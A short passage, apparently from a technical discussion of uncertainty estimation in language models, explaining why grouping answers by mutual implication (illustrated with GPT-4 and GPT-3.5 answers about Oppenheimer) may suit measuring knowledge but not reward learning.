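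These methods measure uncertainty and leave the model's training unchanged. Their groups may also be wrong for learning a reward. GPT-4's longer answer about Oppenheimer implies GPT-3.5's short one, but the short answer doesn't imply the added detail, so a test of mutual implication puts them in separate groups. Someone checking whether the model knows the fact would want them grouped together, since both answers are no, but they had to be kept separate for the annotators in that experiment, who chose by length and detail.
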